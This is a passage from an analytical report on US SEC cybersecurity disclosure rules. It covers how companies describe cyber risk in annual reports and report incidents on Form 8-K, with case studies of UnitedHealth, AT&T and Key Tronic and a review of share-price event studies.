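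After the attacks, only 55% of the companies described any response to an incident in that year's annual report. In later reports, 97% warned that an attack could hurt their reputation, but just 27% acknowledged that one had. For the loss or exposure of information, the figures were 98% and 49%. Some gap is natural, because not every attack causes every kind of harm, but these companies were all known victims, and many still discussed harm mainly as something that might happen. An earlier study by Peng and Li, which Adams and Moore summarise, found that companies breached between 2013 and 2016 wrote more afterwards, but found no evidence that the quality of the text changed.

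Only 14 of the 61 companies gave any figure for their losses, but the best filings show how much a company can disclose when it chooses to. The broadcaster Sinclair gave the date it identified its October 2021 attack, the lost advertising revenue (about $63 million for the quarter), and the cost of its response. It also reported that its board had set up a cybersecurity subcommittee.

The clothing company Guess, by contrast, published the same sentence about continuing to invest in hardware, networks and cybersecurity in 2018, 2019 and 2020, and made only small changes to the wording over the next three years. It gave no amounts, which is normal. *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital* describes disclosures of security spending as scant even after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and 2018.

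About a third of the companies described the damage from cyber incidents as immaterial. Adams and Moore argue that investors learn little from this label. Among the 14 companies that gave figures, the median loss was $17.9 million for the six that called the damage immaterial and $44.5 million for the eight that did not, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. But with so few companies, even a large difference could fail to reach significance. Four of the eight had lost more than 1% of their annual revenue, compared with one of the six. The label may therefore be more informative than Adams and Moore argue.

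The study also examined whether companies that describe their defences suffer less from attacks. Before the attack, 26 of the 47 companies that gave no figure for losses had mentioned measures to reduce risk, compared with 4 of the 14 that gave a figure. This gap could easily be due to chance, and a company that gives no figure may still have lost a great deal. The study has no comparison group of similar companies that weren't attacked, so it can't show whether the victims' earlier reports contained any warning signs.

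### Is the text becoming more alike?

The largest companies disclose much the same things. Gibson Dunn's *Cybersecurity Overview* (2024) examined the first Item 1C sections of 97 companies in the S&P 100. Of these, 98% mentioned using consultants, auditors or other outside help, 96% described audits or drills to test readiness, and 87% had a plan for responding to incidents. Investors can't use a statement to choose between companies when nearly all of them make it.

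The required statement on past and likely material effects could be more revealing, but 40% answered no to both parts in words close to those of the rule. More than half of that group added a qualifier such as "not aware". Another 22% didn't answer in Item 1C, although most of them referred readers to the risk factors.

Gibson Dunn, which advises companies on these filings, emphasised how much the sections varied. They ranged from 368 to 2,023 words and averaged 980. The sections could still be boilerplate, because companies can cover the same topics at very different lengths.

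In Gibson Dunn's survey, 26% of companies mentioned having cyber insurance and 14% mentioned directors with security skills, although the SEC's rule requires neither disclosure. Gibson Dunn thinks the reason may be that Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that rates companies' governance for investors, checks whether companies disclose these facts. If so, rating companies on specific disclosures can elicit facts that a broad duty to describe processes does not.

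There are two reasons to expect the text to become more uniform. From the second year on, every company could read its competitors' sections before writing its own. And the SEC put little pressure on companies to be more specific. By the end of November 2024, its staff had sent only five letters commenting on Item 1C, and two of those just asked for a section the company had left out.

Bohn and Schiereck's *The Impact of the 2018 SEC Guidance* found a similar pattern in information security disclosures in healthcare. After the guidance, the overall similarity of the text stayed stable, but disclosures within the same industry converged. A measure that compares every company with every other could therefore miss convergence among close competitors, the companies an investor is most likely to compare.

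There is little evidence on Item 1C after its first year. CSO Online's *Cybersecurity trends in SEC filings* (2026) compares the Item 1C sections of 200 large companies in 2024 and 2025 and finds very little change. The number that gave responsibility for security to a CISO rose from 137 to 142, and the number that cited the main NIST security framework rose from 113 to 118. These small increases could mean that companies are slowly converging on the most common answers, but they could also be errors. The study used two language models to extract the facts, and a check of the cases where they disagreed changed between 10% and 30% of the entries, depending on the question.

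The comparison also counts topics, so it would miss companies that copied each other's sentences. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the wording across the first three years. Such a study would need to measure how similar each company's section is to its close competitors' sections, and whether the similarity grows each year.

Companies have meanwhile kept adding to their older risk factor sections. *Cybersecurity Risk Factor Disclosure Trends* (Morrison, 2026) summarises a report by the data firm Intelligize that found cyber risk disclosures in those sections increased every year from January 2023 to February 2026. Item 1C has not replaced the general warnings, so investors now have two growing sets of disclosures to read.

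Trade associations are more certain that companies' disclosures have become alike. According to a summary by LexBlog, SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) argues that Item 106 has led companies to publish similar boilerplate that is of no use to investors but still creates security risks. The complaint about boilerplate fits much of the evidence from the first year, although the associations want lighter rules and so have an interest in making it. The claim about security risks is harder to accept, because if companies all publish much the same general description, an attacker learns almost nothing from it about which of them would be easiest to break into.

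## What companies reported after cyber incidents

An incident report is easier to check than an annual description of procedures, because readers can compare it with what later comes out about the same attack. But Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found that companies filed far fewer incident reports in the rule's first year than the growth in ransomware would suggest, and that those reports contained little detail.

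### How many reports there are

Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), a law firm's review of the first year, counted 26 companies that reported an incident under Item 1.05, the mandatory heading. Another 34 reports in 2024 came under Item 8.01, the voluntary heading. Block's *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) counted 36 companies that had used Item 1.05 by November 12, 2025. The two counts suggest that about ten companies used it for the first time in 2025 up to that date.

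| Period | Companies using Item 1.05 | Companies using Item 8.01 |
|---|---|---|
| December 18, 2023 to May 20, 2024 | 17 | 6 |
| May 21 to December 31, 2024 | 9 | 28 |
| January 1 to November 12, 2025 | about 10 | no comparable count |
| March 1 to August 18, 2026 | at least 12 | at least 17 |

The rows come from different counts, so they are only roughly comparable. They also leave out some incidents. A few companies report incidents under Item 7.01, a heading for news that a company must not give to some investors before others. Hunton's *An Update on SEC Cybersecurity Reporting* notes that others mention an incident only in a quarterly or annual report.

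ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) gives a lower count, which it attributes to Debevoise, of 29 companies under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01 by May 21, 2026. The count of 29 can't be complete, because Debevoise had already counted 26 companies by the end of 2024 and at least five more filed between March and May 2026.

Counting filings instead of companies causes the opposite error, because one attack can produce several filings. River Financial, an Alabama bank, reported a ransomware attack on June 25, 2026 and filed at least three amendments over the next five weeks, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a seller of filing data. *Form 8-K Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends* (Morrison, 2025) reports that the law firm Wilson Sonsini found 80 filings about 55 incidents in the rule's first thirteen months. Block's 54 reports include three each from UnitedHealth, First American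 and Key Tronic. Block treats these as separate incidents, although UnitedHealth's three were all about one attack.

It is unclear whether the rule increased the total number of public reports. The law firm Paul Hastings found a 60% rise in disclosures, according to CyberScoop's *Study finds 'significant uptick' in cybersecurity disclosures to SEC*, but a longer series gives a different picture. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort almost 293,000 Form 8-K filings from January 2022 to June 2026 by the events they described, regardless of the heading the company chose. The model labelled 309 as cyber incidents, only 48 of which were filed under Item 1.05. Since the rule took effect, about two thirds of the incident filings have used other headings, mostly Item 8.01.

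Those proportions imply roughly 165 incident filings in the two years before the rule began and 145 in the thirty months after. By this measure, reporting became less frequent. But the labels contain errors. A stronger model rated about 73% of them correct in a sample covering all types of event, and the accuracy for cyber incidents alone could be higher or lower. The rule may have done more to move reports to a new heading than to increase their number.

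### Reports under the wrong heading

Eleven companies had used Item 1.05 by late March 2024, and Debevoise's *100 Days of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2024) found that they were filing before they could analyse the financial impact. Many wrote that the incident had not had a material impact, or that they did not yet know whether it had, even though the duty to file under Item 1.05 begins only when a company judges an incident material.

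V.F. Corporation, which owns the Vans and North Face brands, filed one of the first reports on December 15, 2023, three days before such reports became mandatory. It wrote that it did not yet know the full scope of the attack and had not determined whether the effect on its finances was likely to be material. On January 5, the SEC's staff asked it to describe the affected operations and all material impacts, including any harm to its reputation or supplier relationships. V.F. filed an amendment on January 18 with more details about the incident but identified no additional material impacts.

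Michelle Reed of Paul Hastings told CyberScoop that companies were probably disclosing very quickly to avoid a penalty for lateness. The text of Item 1.05, the mandatory heading, did not forbid voluntary reports, so filing early under it must have looked like the safe choice.

The SEC's staff responded on May 21, 2024 with the statement that encouraged companies to use Item 8.01 for incidents they had judged immaterial or had not yet reached a decision on. Gerding (2024) added in *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* that a company should file again under Item 1.05 if it later judged such an incident material, and that a company that had filed under Item 8.01 still had to decide whether the incident was material without unreasonable delay.

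Gerding's statement had no legal force, but between May 24 and July 26 the staff followed it with letters to 14 companies that had used Item 1.05. Companies quickly shifted toward Item 8.01. Before the statement, almost three times as many companies had used Item 1.05 as Item 8.01. For the rest of 2024, three times as many used Item 8.01 as Item 1.05.

The mandatory reports also became more informative on average. Before the statement, only two of the 17 companies that used Item 1.05 identified a material impact in their first filing, compared with five of the nine that used it afterwards. However, much of this improvement came from companies moving other reports to a different heading. Across both headings, the share of first filings that identified a material impact rose only from 9% (2 of 23) to 14% (5 of 37). Investors could now learn more from the heading, but most incident reports still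 described no material impact.

The reports themselves also appear to have improved. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that recent filings, especially those under Item 1.05, gave more detail about affected systems and stolen data. In 2026, several companies explained why they considered an incident material. Amgen, a drug maker, cited the volume and possible sensitivity of files that intruders had copied from its cloud storage. CB Financial Services, a small bank holding company, gave a similar reason after someone processed customers' names, birth dates and Social Security numbers with an unauthorised AI application. That incident involved no hacker and did not interrupt the bank's business, so shareholders needed the explanation to understand why the bank had filed.

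The headings still don't reliably separate serious incidents from minor ones. Stryker, which makes medical devices, reported on March 11, 2026 that an attack had disrupted its business worldwide, but it used Item 8.01 because it had not decided whether the impact would be material. On April 9, it concluded that the attack had materially affected its operations and first-quarter results. River Financial, by contrast, filed under Item 1.05 before deciding whether its incident was material.

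Companies can also report similar incidents under different headings. In July 2026 the student loan company Navient used Item 1.05 after thieves took borrowers' Social Security numbers from a law firm it employed. A week later SR Bancorp used Item 8.01 after an intruder took bank customers' Social Security numbers from its accountants. Both choices may have been correct, since the number of customers affected and the likely consequences can differ greatly.

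For an investor, an Item 8.01 report could mean that the company has ruled out a material impact or that it hasn't finished assessing it. Debevoise found that only three companies in 2024, about one in eleven of those that filed under Item 8.01, later filed under Item 1.05. One of the three still said in its Item 1.05 report that it expected no material effect on its finances.

### What the reports contain

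Paul Hastings found that fewer than 10% of disclosures detailed the incident's material impact. BreachRx reviewed 71 filings from 47 companies and found such details in 12 of them (16.9%), according to Axios' *SEC disclosure rules baffle companies, one year later*. BreachRx also found that 52% of the filings contained only vague, standard language, while the other 48% gave some specifics about the company's response. BreachRx sells software for managing incident response, so it benefits if companies think their reports are inadequate.

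These percentages overstate how evasive companies were. A company that uses Item 8.01 because it considers an incident immaterial has no material impact to describe, so the share of filings describing one would be low even if every company were candid. Debevoise's figures for Item 1.05 alone are a fairer test, because that item is meant for material incidents. Seven of the 26 companies identified a material impact in their first report and two more did so in an amendment, which is still only 35%.

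Companies were more forthcoming about what had happened. Seventeen of the 26 reported disrupted operations, which are hard to hide and usually obvious within hours. In 14 cases, the company's own response caused at least part of the disruption, such as when it took systems offline to stop the attack from spreading.

Twenty of the 26 companies reported that intruders had reached or copied data. Six of those described the kind of data in their first report, nine did so in an amendment, and five never did. Six companies identified the suspected attackers by name or type. None reported paying a ransom, though one warned that it might. Half of the 26 filed at least one amendment.

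Companies filed their first reports under Item 1.05 quickly, a median of four and a half business days after detecting the incident and an average of just under eight. Before the rule, companies took an average of 80 days to disclose a breach after discovering it, according to Audit Analytics figures that the SEC cited. Comparing these figures exaggerates how much the rule sped up disclosure, because the two sets of incidents are very different. The older data include many thefts of records, which are less likely to lead to a report under Item 1.05. It may take a company months to work out whose records a thief copied, whereas it knows at once that ransomware has stopped its factories.

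A June 2024 attack showed how little the word "material" can reveal about a cyber incident's severity. Criminals disabled CDK Global's software, which thousands of US car dealerships use to sell and service cars. CDK's parent, Brookfield Business Partners, wrote in July that it did not expect a material impact, although CyberScoop reported a $25 million ransom payment. Some listed dealership groups wrote that the attack had hurt their business but did not call the impact material. Someone who read only one of these reports could easily have missed that the attack had disrupted much of an industry.

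### UnitedHealth: a prompt report with little in it

UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, owns Change Healthcare, whose systems carry claims and payments between pharmacies, hospitals and insurers. On February 21, 2024, UnitedHealth discovered intruders and disconnected those systems. Pharmacies across the country could not process insurance claims, and many patients knew something was wrong before UnitedHealth disclosed the intrusion to shareholders in a filing.

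UnitedHealth reported the attack under Item 1.05 the next day. It said that it suspected attackers associated with a nation state and could not estimate how long the disruption would last. It had not determined that the attack was likely to materially affect its finances.

UnitedHealth's suspicion that a nation state was behind the attack was mistaken. Within about a week, a ransomware group called BlackCat claimed the attack, and Change Healthcare confirmed that the group was responsible. Debevoise describes an unnamed company that first blamed a nation state and later amended its report to identify a cybercrime group, which fits UnitedHealth. The press reported the correction before the company filed it. An early filing can therefore mislead investors even when the company is honest.

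In early March, researchers who track criminals' bitcoin accounts spotted a payment of about $22 million that appeared to come from the victim. UnitedHealth confirmed in April that it had paid a ransom, and its chief executive, Andrew Witty, gave the amount in Senate testimony on May 1. He also told the senators that the intruders had entered on February 12, nine days before the company noticed, through a remote-access portal that did not require a two-step login. This was probably the most useful fact about the attack for other hospitals and insurers.

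UnitedHealth reported the financial cost in its ordinary quarterly results. In April, it put the effect on its first quarter at $872 million, less than 1% of its revenue for the period. The number of people affected took much longer to establish. UnitedHealth said in April that the data could cover a substantial proportion of Americans. The federal health department's public list of breaches showed 100 million people in October 2024, and UnitedHealth raised the estimate to about 190 million the following January.

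The first filing promptly confirmed the attack to investors, which has some value when rumours are circulating. It did much less to warn patients, who needed to know whether thieves had their medical and personal records.

### AT&T: a delay for the police

Hackers copied AT&T's call logs between April 14 and April 25, 2024. The copying was still under way on April 19, when AT&T learned that a hacker claimed to have taken the logs. The Justice Department then approved delays in disclosure, so the public did not learn of the theft until July 12.

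The logs were in AT&T's account with Snowflake, a cloud data company. Hackers had also stolen data from other Snowflake customers. Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, reported a breach on May 31, and the campaign was public knowledge by early June. But AT&T's customers did not learn that nearly all of them were affected until the company's announcement in July. Two days later, *Wired* reported that AT&T had paid a hacker about $370,000 to delete the data.

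The filing was fairly specific about what the thieves had taken. The stolen logs showed which numbers customers had contacted, but not the content of calls or texts. Even this limited information could have helped customers if they had received it earlier. A journalist or an abused spouse, for example, might have wanted to know that someone could trace their contacts. The delay may have helped investigators, but outsiders can't weigh that benefit against the harm to customers because the reasons for the delay are largely secret.

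SEC staff then questioned AT&T's use of Item 1.05 in a July 26 letter, asking for more about the incident and its possible effects, including legal and reputational ones. AT&T replied on July 31. The staff closed the review on August 19 but, according to Debevoise, disagreed with AT&T's view that an incident could be material without any material impact to disclose. The staff's position makes sense for investors, because a company that thinks its shareholders would care about an incident should be able to explain why, even if the reason is a loss of trust rather than a financial loss.

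### Key Tronic: a small company with a large loss

Key Tronic, a contract manufacturer of electronics in Washington State, detected intruders on May 6, 2024. Four days later, it reported the attack under Item 1.05 and wrote that it had lost access to some of the software it used for operations and financial reporting. It could not yet describe the full scope or impact of the attack.

In late May a ransomware group called Black Basta published what it claimed was more than 500 gigabytes of Key Tronic's files. The public, including any employees who followed such news, could then learn that the attackers had taken data as well as disrupted production. The company confirmed the theft in an amendment on June 14 and acknowledged that the data included some personal information.

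The amendment was otherwise much more informative than most. Key Tronic disclosed that it had stopped production in the United States and Mexico for about two weeks, had spent about $600,000 on outside experts, and expected a material impact on that quarter's results. In August it estimated that the attack had cost about $2.3 million in extra expenses and $15 million in lost revenue, roughly a tenth of its normal quarterly revenue. It expected to recover most of the lost orders the following year.

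This is close to what the SEC had hoped for, since an investor could follow the damage from a vague first notice to a dollar figure within three months. But Key Tronic may have been no more candid than UnitedHealth or AT&T. An attack that stops most of a small manufacturer's production has a large, easily measured effect, while a giant company can absorb a much larger loss without a visible change in its annual results. The rule seems to work best for incidents like Key Tronic's, which are not necessarily the ones that harm the most people.

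### The incidents that nobody reported

These reports cover only a selected group of incidents. For an incident to appear under Item 1.05, someone must detect it, managers must hear about it and judge it material, and the company must then obey the rule. The reports can't show how often each step fails. Several researchers have tried to estimate what is missing by comparing companies' disclosures with evidence from other sources.

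The accounting researchers Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared attacks from 2010 to 2015 that companies disclosed themselves with attacks that outsiders uncovered, using the fall in share price to measure severity. Shares fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a company disclosed an attack, and by 3.56% in the month after outsiders revealed a hidden one (*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They concluded that companies had withheld the more serious attacks.

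Part of the gap may have other causes. Outsiders are more likely to uncover a large theft than a small one, and investors may punish a company for hiding an attack as well as for suffering it. But Amir and colleagues found the same pattern with two other measures of severity, one based on companies' own damage estimates and the other on the type and number of records stolen.

The study also estimated that managers disclosed an attack only when investors thought there was at least a 40% chance that one had happened. This resembles the theory in which a company can hide bad news as long as outsiders doubt that it has any. The study predates the 2023 rule, which was meant to take away this choice for material incidents.

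In *The Dark Web and Capital Markets*, Brau, Itkonen and colleagues (2025) looked for undisclosed breaches using weekly counts of dark-web offers to sell data from companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange. The counts covered 2020 to early 2025. Offers rose sharply before 215 breaches that became public, peaking three to four months before disclosure. The researchers also found similar surges that no disclosure had followed, which they called "shadow breaches". These were about as common as the disclosed breaches.

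Only 44 of the 215 disclosed breaches appeared in SEC filings. Another 127 became public through reports to state attorneys general, which breach notification laws require. If every shadow breach were real, companies would have disclosed about half of all breaches, and SEC filings would have covered about a tenth.

That is probably too pessimistic. Thieves sometimes advertise old or invented data, although the researchers tried to limit this problem by counting only sustained, unusually high activity. Many real thefts would also be immaterial to shareholders. Two of the five authors work for Cyber Intelligence House, which collected the data and sells dark web monitoring. Most of the study period came before the SEC's rule.

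The study also suggests that some companies stay silent because they don't know about a theft. Companies that mentioned monitoring the dark web in their annual reports were more likely to disclose breaches. This doesn't prove that monitoring caused the disclosures, since careful companies may be more likely both to monitor and to disclose.

Breaches that companies reported to the SEC or to states provide a rougher check. *The Sustained Negative Impacts of Cyber Incidents on Shareholder Value* (Mishra, 2026) presents a study of these reports by the governance adviser ISS. The study found 176 incidents at companies in the Russell 3000 share index from 2022 to 2024 that each affected at least 10,000 people, or about 59 a year. Only 26 companies reported incidents under Item 1.05 in roughly the first year of the rule. Even if each of their incidents had been that large, they would have amounted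 to less than half of a typical year's total. The other companies did not necessarily break the rule, because a theft of 10,000 records may matter little to a large company's shareholders.

Using ransomware groups' own websites, the security firm BlackFog counted 2,160 undisclosed attacks worldwide in the first quarter of 2026 and only 264 disclosed ones (CIO Dive, 2026). Most organisations worldwide have no duty to report to the SEC, and criminals have reasons to exaggerate, so the ratio is weak evidence of how well US listed companies comply. To estimate how many reports are missing under Item 1.05, researchers would need an independent list of incidents that were material to shareholders. Breach databases usually record how many people had their data stolen, but not which contracts a company stood to lose or how long its factories were idle.

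## What share price studies found

If an incident report contains new and important information, the company's share price should move when the report appears. Researchers test this with event studies, which measure whether a share price moved unusually around an announcement. The SEC relied on such studies to justify its 2023 rule, citing work by accounting professors at the University of Maryland that found share prices fall when companies announce cyber incidents.

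### How an event study works

Suppose the dental company from the earlier example reports its breach on a Wednesday evening. Its shares closed at $40.00 that day and close at $38.40 on Thursday, a fall of 4%. But the whole market fell by 1% on Thursday, so the breach probably doesn't explain all of the fall. The simplest correction is to subtract the market's return:

abnormal return = −4% − (−1%) = −3%.

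A more careful version allows for how strongly the company's shares usually follow the market. If they typically move 1.5 times as far as the market, a researcher would have expected them to fall 1.5% without a breach, so the abnormal return is −2.5%. For a company worth $1 billion, that is a loss of $25 million. Researchers often add up the abnormal returns over several days, because news can leak early and investors can take time to react.

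A single company's abnormal return is weak evidence, because its shares can easily move 2% on an ordinary day. Researchers therefore average the abnormal returns of many companies so the random movements largely cancel out.

The random movements cancel out only if they are unrelated, and *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) argues that standard tests don't account for this. When one attack hits several companies at once, as the attack on CDK did, their shares may fall together, so ten victims of one attack provide less evidence than ten victims of separate attacks. Shares can also become more volatile around an announcement, and researchers who assume the volatility of calmer weeks will then mistake noise for an effect. Well-known early studies of cyber incidents corrected for neither problem.

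Some of the older results may therefore be weaker than they look. Haapamäki and Sihvonen cite Spanos and Angelis, whose 2016 review of 45 event studies concluded that a reported breach led to a significantly negative abnormal return in about three quarters of cases. They also cite a 2003 study by Campbell and colleagues, which found that share prices fell significantly after intruders reached confidential data, but typically not after attacks that defaced a website or knocked it offline. Investors seem to distinguish between types of incident, so an average over all of them can hide large differences.

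### Share prices after Item 1.05 reports

Block examined 54 reports that companies filed under Item 1.05 up to November 12, 2025. The companies' share prices fell by an average of 3.07% from the close on the day before the report to the close five trading days after it. If the true average were zero, there would be about a 1% chance of a fall this large. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell 7.49% on average, while shares in larger companies rose 0.43%. Technology companies' shares did no worse than others.

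These are raw returns, so they include market-wide movements on the same days. Because US shares rose over most of this period, Block's average probably understates the fall slightly. The study also doesn't exclude companies that published other important news in the same week, such as quarterly results.

Another problem is that Block counts the 54 reports as separate incidents, though only 36 companies filed them. UnitedHealth's second and third reports amend its first (Board Cybersecurity, *2024-02-22 UNITEDHEALTH GROUP INC Cybersecurity Incident*, 2024), and the other two companies that filed three times were also each updating a single report. The August 2024 report from Key Tronic (2024) is headed "Amendment No. 2". The SEC's database also labels the January 2024 report from First American Financial (2024), a title insurer, as an amendment.

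Most of the other repeats are probably amendments too. *Cybersecurity Disclosures*, edgar.tools' commercial list of Item 1.05 reports, marks 18 reports from the same period as amendments.

Amendments can contain real news. Key Tronic's shares fell by 2.4% in the five days after its vague first report. They fell by another 5.8% after the June amendment, which revealed that production had stopped for two weeks, and by 4.0% after the August amendment gave the cost. But many amendments add little, so combining them with first reports makes the result harder to interpret. The returns on the edgar.tools list, which appear to be raw, let readers separate the two.

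| Item 1.05 reports up to November 2025 | Reports with a listed return | Average five-day return |
|---|---|---|
| First reports | 32 | −5.0% |
| First reports, leaving out Zoomcar | 31 | −3.4% |
| Amendments | 17 | +0.1% |

The share price of Zoomcar, a car-sharing company, fell by 55.6%. If Block's data include the same figure, Zoomcar accounts for about 1 percentage point of the 3.07% average fall and about 2 points of the 7.49% fall for small companies.

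But the general pattern doesn't depend on Zoomcar. Shares fell after 24 of the 32 first reports, and the median return was −3.4%. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of at least 24 falls would be about 1 in 290. Removing the amendments therefore strengthens Block's main finding. The list has no returns for the first reports of several large companies, including UnitedHealth and Microsoft, so the average for all companies may be somewhat closer to zero.

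The difference between small and large companies is plausible, because an attack that costs $15 million in revenue matters far more to Key Tronic than it would to AT&T. But Block sorted companies by their market value at the time he collected the data, not their value before the incident. A company could therefore count as small because its shares collapsed after its report, though this probably affected only a few companies near the $2 billion line.

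Lindlaw and Finkle's *New SEC Cyber Disclosures Met With a Yawn*, which covered more kinds of report, found a weaker reaction. It followed 43 companies that disclosed cyber incidents on Form 8-K up to September 30, 2024. That is too many companies to have all reported under Item 1.05, so the study must include voluntary reports. Share prices fell by an average of 0.7% on the first trading day. They rose by more than 0.5% at 18 companies and fell by more than 0.5% at 17. After a week the average fall was 2.1%, with 23 companies down and 16 up.

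Lindlaw and Finkle, who advise companies on communications after cyber incidents, concluded that investors mostly did not react. That seems fair for the incidents they studied, many of which the companies themselves considered immaterial. But the later evidence points to a modest but real fall in share prices after first reports under Item 1.05.

### How small an effect these studies can detect

Small samples limit what any study of the rule can find. Returns in Block's study had a standard deviation of 9.36%, which means that a company's shares commonly rose or fell by that much around the average. The uncertainty in the average itself, called the standard error, is this figure divided by the square root of the number of reports:

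9.36% / √54 ≈ 1.27 percentage points.

Block used a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall. At the usual 5% level, such a test counts a fall as significant if it is more than 1.645 standard errors from zero, or about 2.1%. To pass this mark 80% of the time, the true average fall has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

(1.645 + 0.84) × 1.27 ≈ 3.2%.

The study could reliably detect only an effect of about 3.2% or more. If the true average fall were 1%, it would find a significant effect only about one time in five, and the estimated fall would then be at least 2.1%, more than double the true figure. Significant results from small samples therefore tend to exaggerate the effect. The 95% confidence interval for Block's average runs from a fall of about 0.5% to one of about 5.6%.

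With only the 36 companies' first reports, the smallest detectable effect would rise to about 3.9%, if the returns varied as much. Detecting a 1% fall reliably would require about 540 reports, which would take companies almost three decades to file at the rate of the rule's first two years. But for a company worth $100 billion, a 1% fall is a loss of $1 billion.

Block's returns cover six trading days. If the random movements are about the same size each day, a one-day window would reduce the standard deviation to about 3.8%, and the same 54 reports could then reveal an effect of about 1.3%. But a one-day window would miss any slower reaction, and the average fall Lindlaw and Finkle found tripled between the first day and the end of the first week.

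Long windows have the opposite problem, because many other things happen to a company over that time. The ISS study of 176 large breaches found that the affected companies trailed the market by almost 4.9% after 250 trading days, or about a year. That would be a much more serious loss than most short-term studies suggest. If the typical share's yearly return differs from the market's by 35 percentage points, the standard error for 176 incidents is about 2.6 points, so the estimated loss is slightly less than two standard errors, which is suggestive but far from certain. Companies that suffer large breaches may also differ from the rest of the market in ways that affect their returns.

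### Attacks that companies withheld

Event studies can include only attacks that became public, and companies influence which ones do. Amir, Levi and Livne argue on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that earlier studies therefore understated the damage attacks do. They report that shares fell by about 3.6% after outsiders revealed an attack the company had withheld, compared with 0.7% after a company disclosed one itself.

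If withheld attacks were as common as disclosed ones, the average loss over all attacks would be about 2.1%, roughly three times the loss measured from disclosed attacks alone. That figure is too high if investors were partly punishing concealment. But if companies hide their worst attacks, measuring only disclosed attacks understates the average loss.

The 2023 rule should reduce this bias by forcing companies to report serious attacks they would once have hidden. The average price fall after disclosure could then grow even if attacks became no more harmful. Reports of minor incidents shrink the average fall. Researchers comparing price reactions before and after the rule would therefore have to match incidents of similar severity, which is difficult when so many reports leave out the severity.

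How a breach becomes public may also affect the share price reaction. In a 2024 study that Haapamäki and Sihvonen summarise, Gordon and colleagues compared breaches disclosed on Form 8-K with breaches that became public in other ways, such as through the media or a later annual report. Share prices initially fell significantly more after a Form 8-K disclosure, but then recovered more strongly.

One explanation is that investors take a Form 8-K as a sign that the breach is serious, sell quickly, and then correct themselves as they learn more. Another is that companies used the form for a different kind of breach, such as one with a large but temporary effect on operations. In either case, a study that stops after a day or two could overstate the lasting loss.

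### Annual reports and the wording of Item 1C

Haapamäki and Sihvonen tested whether investors react to the yearly account of cyber risk management (Item 1C). They started with the 3,440 annual reports from their text analysis and removed those from companies whose shares were priced at $1 or less. They also removed reports from companies that announced earnings within the three-day window around the filing date, because earnings news would obscure any reaction to Item 1C. This left 1,204 reports.

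For each one, they measured the abnormal return over the three days and ignored its sign, since a revealing section could be good or bad news. They also compared trading volume on those days with normal volume over an earlier period of 60 trading days. They tested whether longer, more specific or more padded sections came with larger price moves or more trading, after allowing for factors such as company size, profitability and industry.

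None of the three characteristics made a significant difference, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out a large effect. Doubling specificity from its average, from one named detail in every 20 words to one in every 10, was associated with a price move about 0.1 percentage points smaller, with a margin of error from 0.8 points smaller to 0.6 points larger. Results were similar for companies with and without a known earlier attack, and for industries with high and low cyber risk. Only 32 companies had reported a cyber incident on Form 8-K in the previous year, so the separate result for that group is too uncertain to be of much use.

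This test compares the wording of different companies' sections. It can't measure the value of having a section at all, because every company in the sample had one. Even if each new section moved its company's share price by 2%, up at well-run companies and down at careless ones, the test would give the same null result as long as the moves were unrelated to the section's length or specificity. To measure the value of having a section, a researcher would need to compare these companies with similar ones that didn't have to publish one.

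The test is also limited by its measures, which don't account for what the details in a section are about. The null result is therefore good evidence that investors don't reward length or named details for their own sake, but weaker evidence that they learn nothing from Item 1C.

Haapamäki and Sihvonen therefore looked instead for signs of interest in the questions and answers between financial analysts and managers when companies present their quarterly results. They measured how prominent cybersecurity was in these exchanges at 345 companies during the first three quarters of 2023 and of 2024. They compared the change at US companies with the change at foreign companies outside the rule. Discussion increased slightly more at the US companies, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

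This comparison comes closer to testing the rule itself, because the foreign companies show what might have happened without it. However, analysts who are interested might still ask no questions, because they have read Item 1C and see no need to.

The last test used downloads from the SEC's website. Some companies forgot to include Item 1C and had to add it later in an amended annual report. These amendments contain little else, so their downloads are a cleaner measure of interest in the section. Haapamäki and Sihvonen compared them with amendments on other subjects, adjusting for how often people had downloaded each original report. The cyber amendments attracted about 25% more downloads than expected, but there were only 11 of them. The margin of error runs from about 14% fewer downloads to about 82% more, so the result is consistent with either little interest in the section or a lot.

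Some research suggests that investors pay attention to cyber risk disclosures mainly when they already have a reason to worry. Chen, Henry and Jiang (2022), in *Is Cybersecurity Risk Factor Disclosure Informative?*, studied companies' first annual reports after a data breach. If a company did not expand its discussion of cyber risk, its share price fell when the report came out. If it did, as investors presumably expected, the price did not react. A disclosure can therefore be useful without moving the share price if it confirms what investors had assumed.

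Disclosures can also be informative long after publication. *Is Prevention Better Than Cure?* examined 1,912 breaches at public companies. Share prices fell less after a breach if the company's earlier disclosures had emphasised preventing attacks, and more if they had emphasised limiting the damage. The study attributes this to shareholders' aversion to losses. But companies that write mostly about recovery may also have weaker defences or expect more trouble, in which case the text predicts the larger fall without causing it. Under either explanation, the earlier text contained information that a test of share prices on the day of the annual report would have missed.

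### Trading before and after the news

Disclosure can also help investors by shortening the time in which insiders know about an attack and other shareholders don't. In a second study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading before the news came out when companies had withheld an attack. Managers were less likely to trade this way when state law clearly required them to report the attack than when disclosure was left to their judgment.

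This evidence predates the 2023 rule. The deadline in Item 1.05 leaves managers less time to trade, but the company still judges whether an incident is material. If state laws restrained managers because they were clear, a duty that depends on materiality may restrain them less than one that depends on the theft of certain data.

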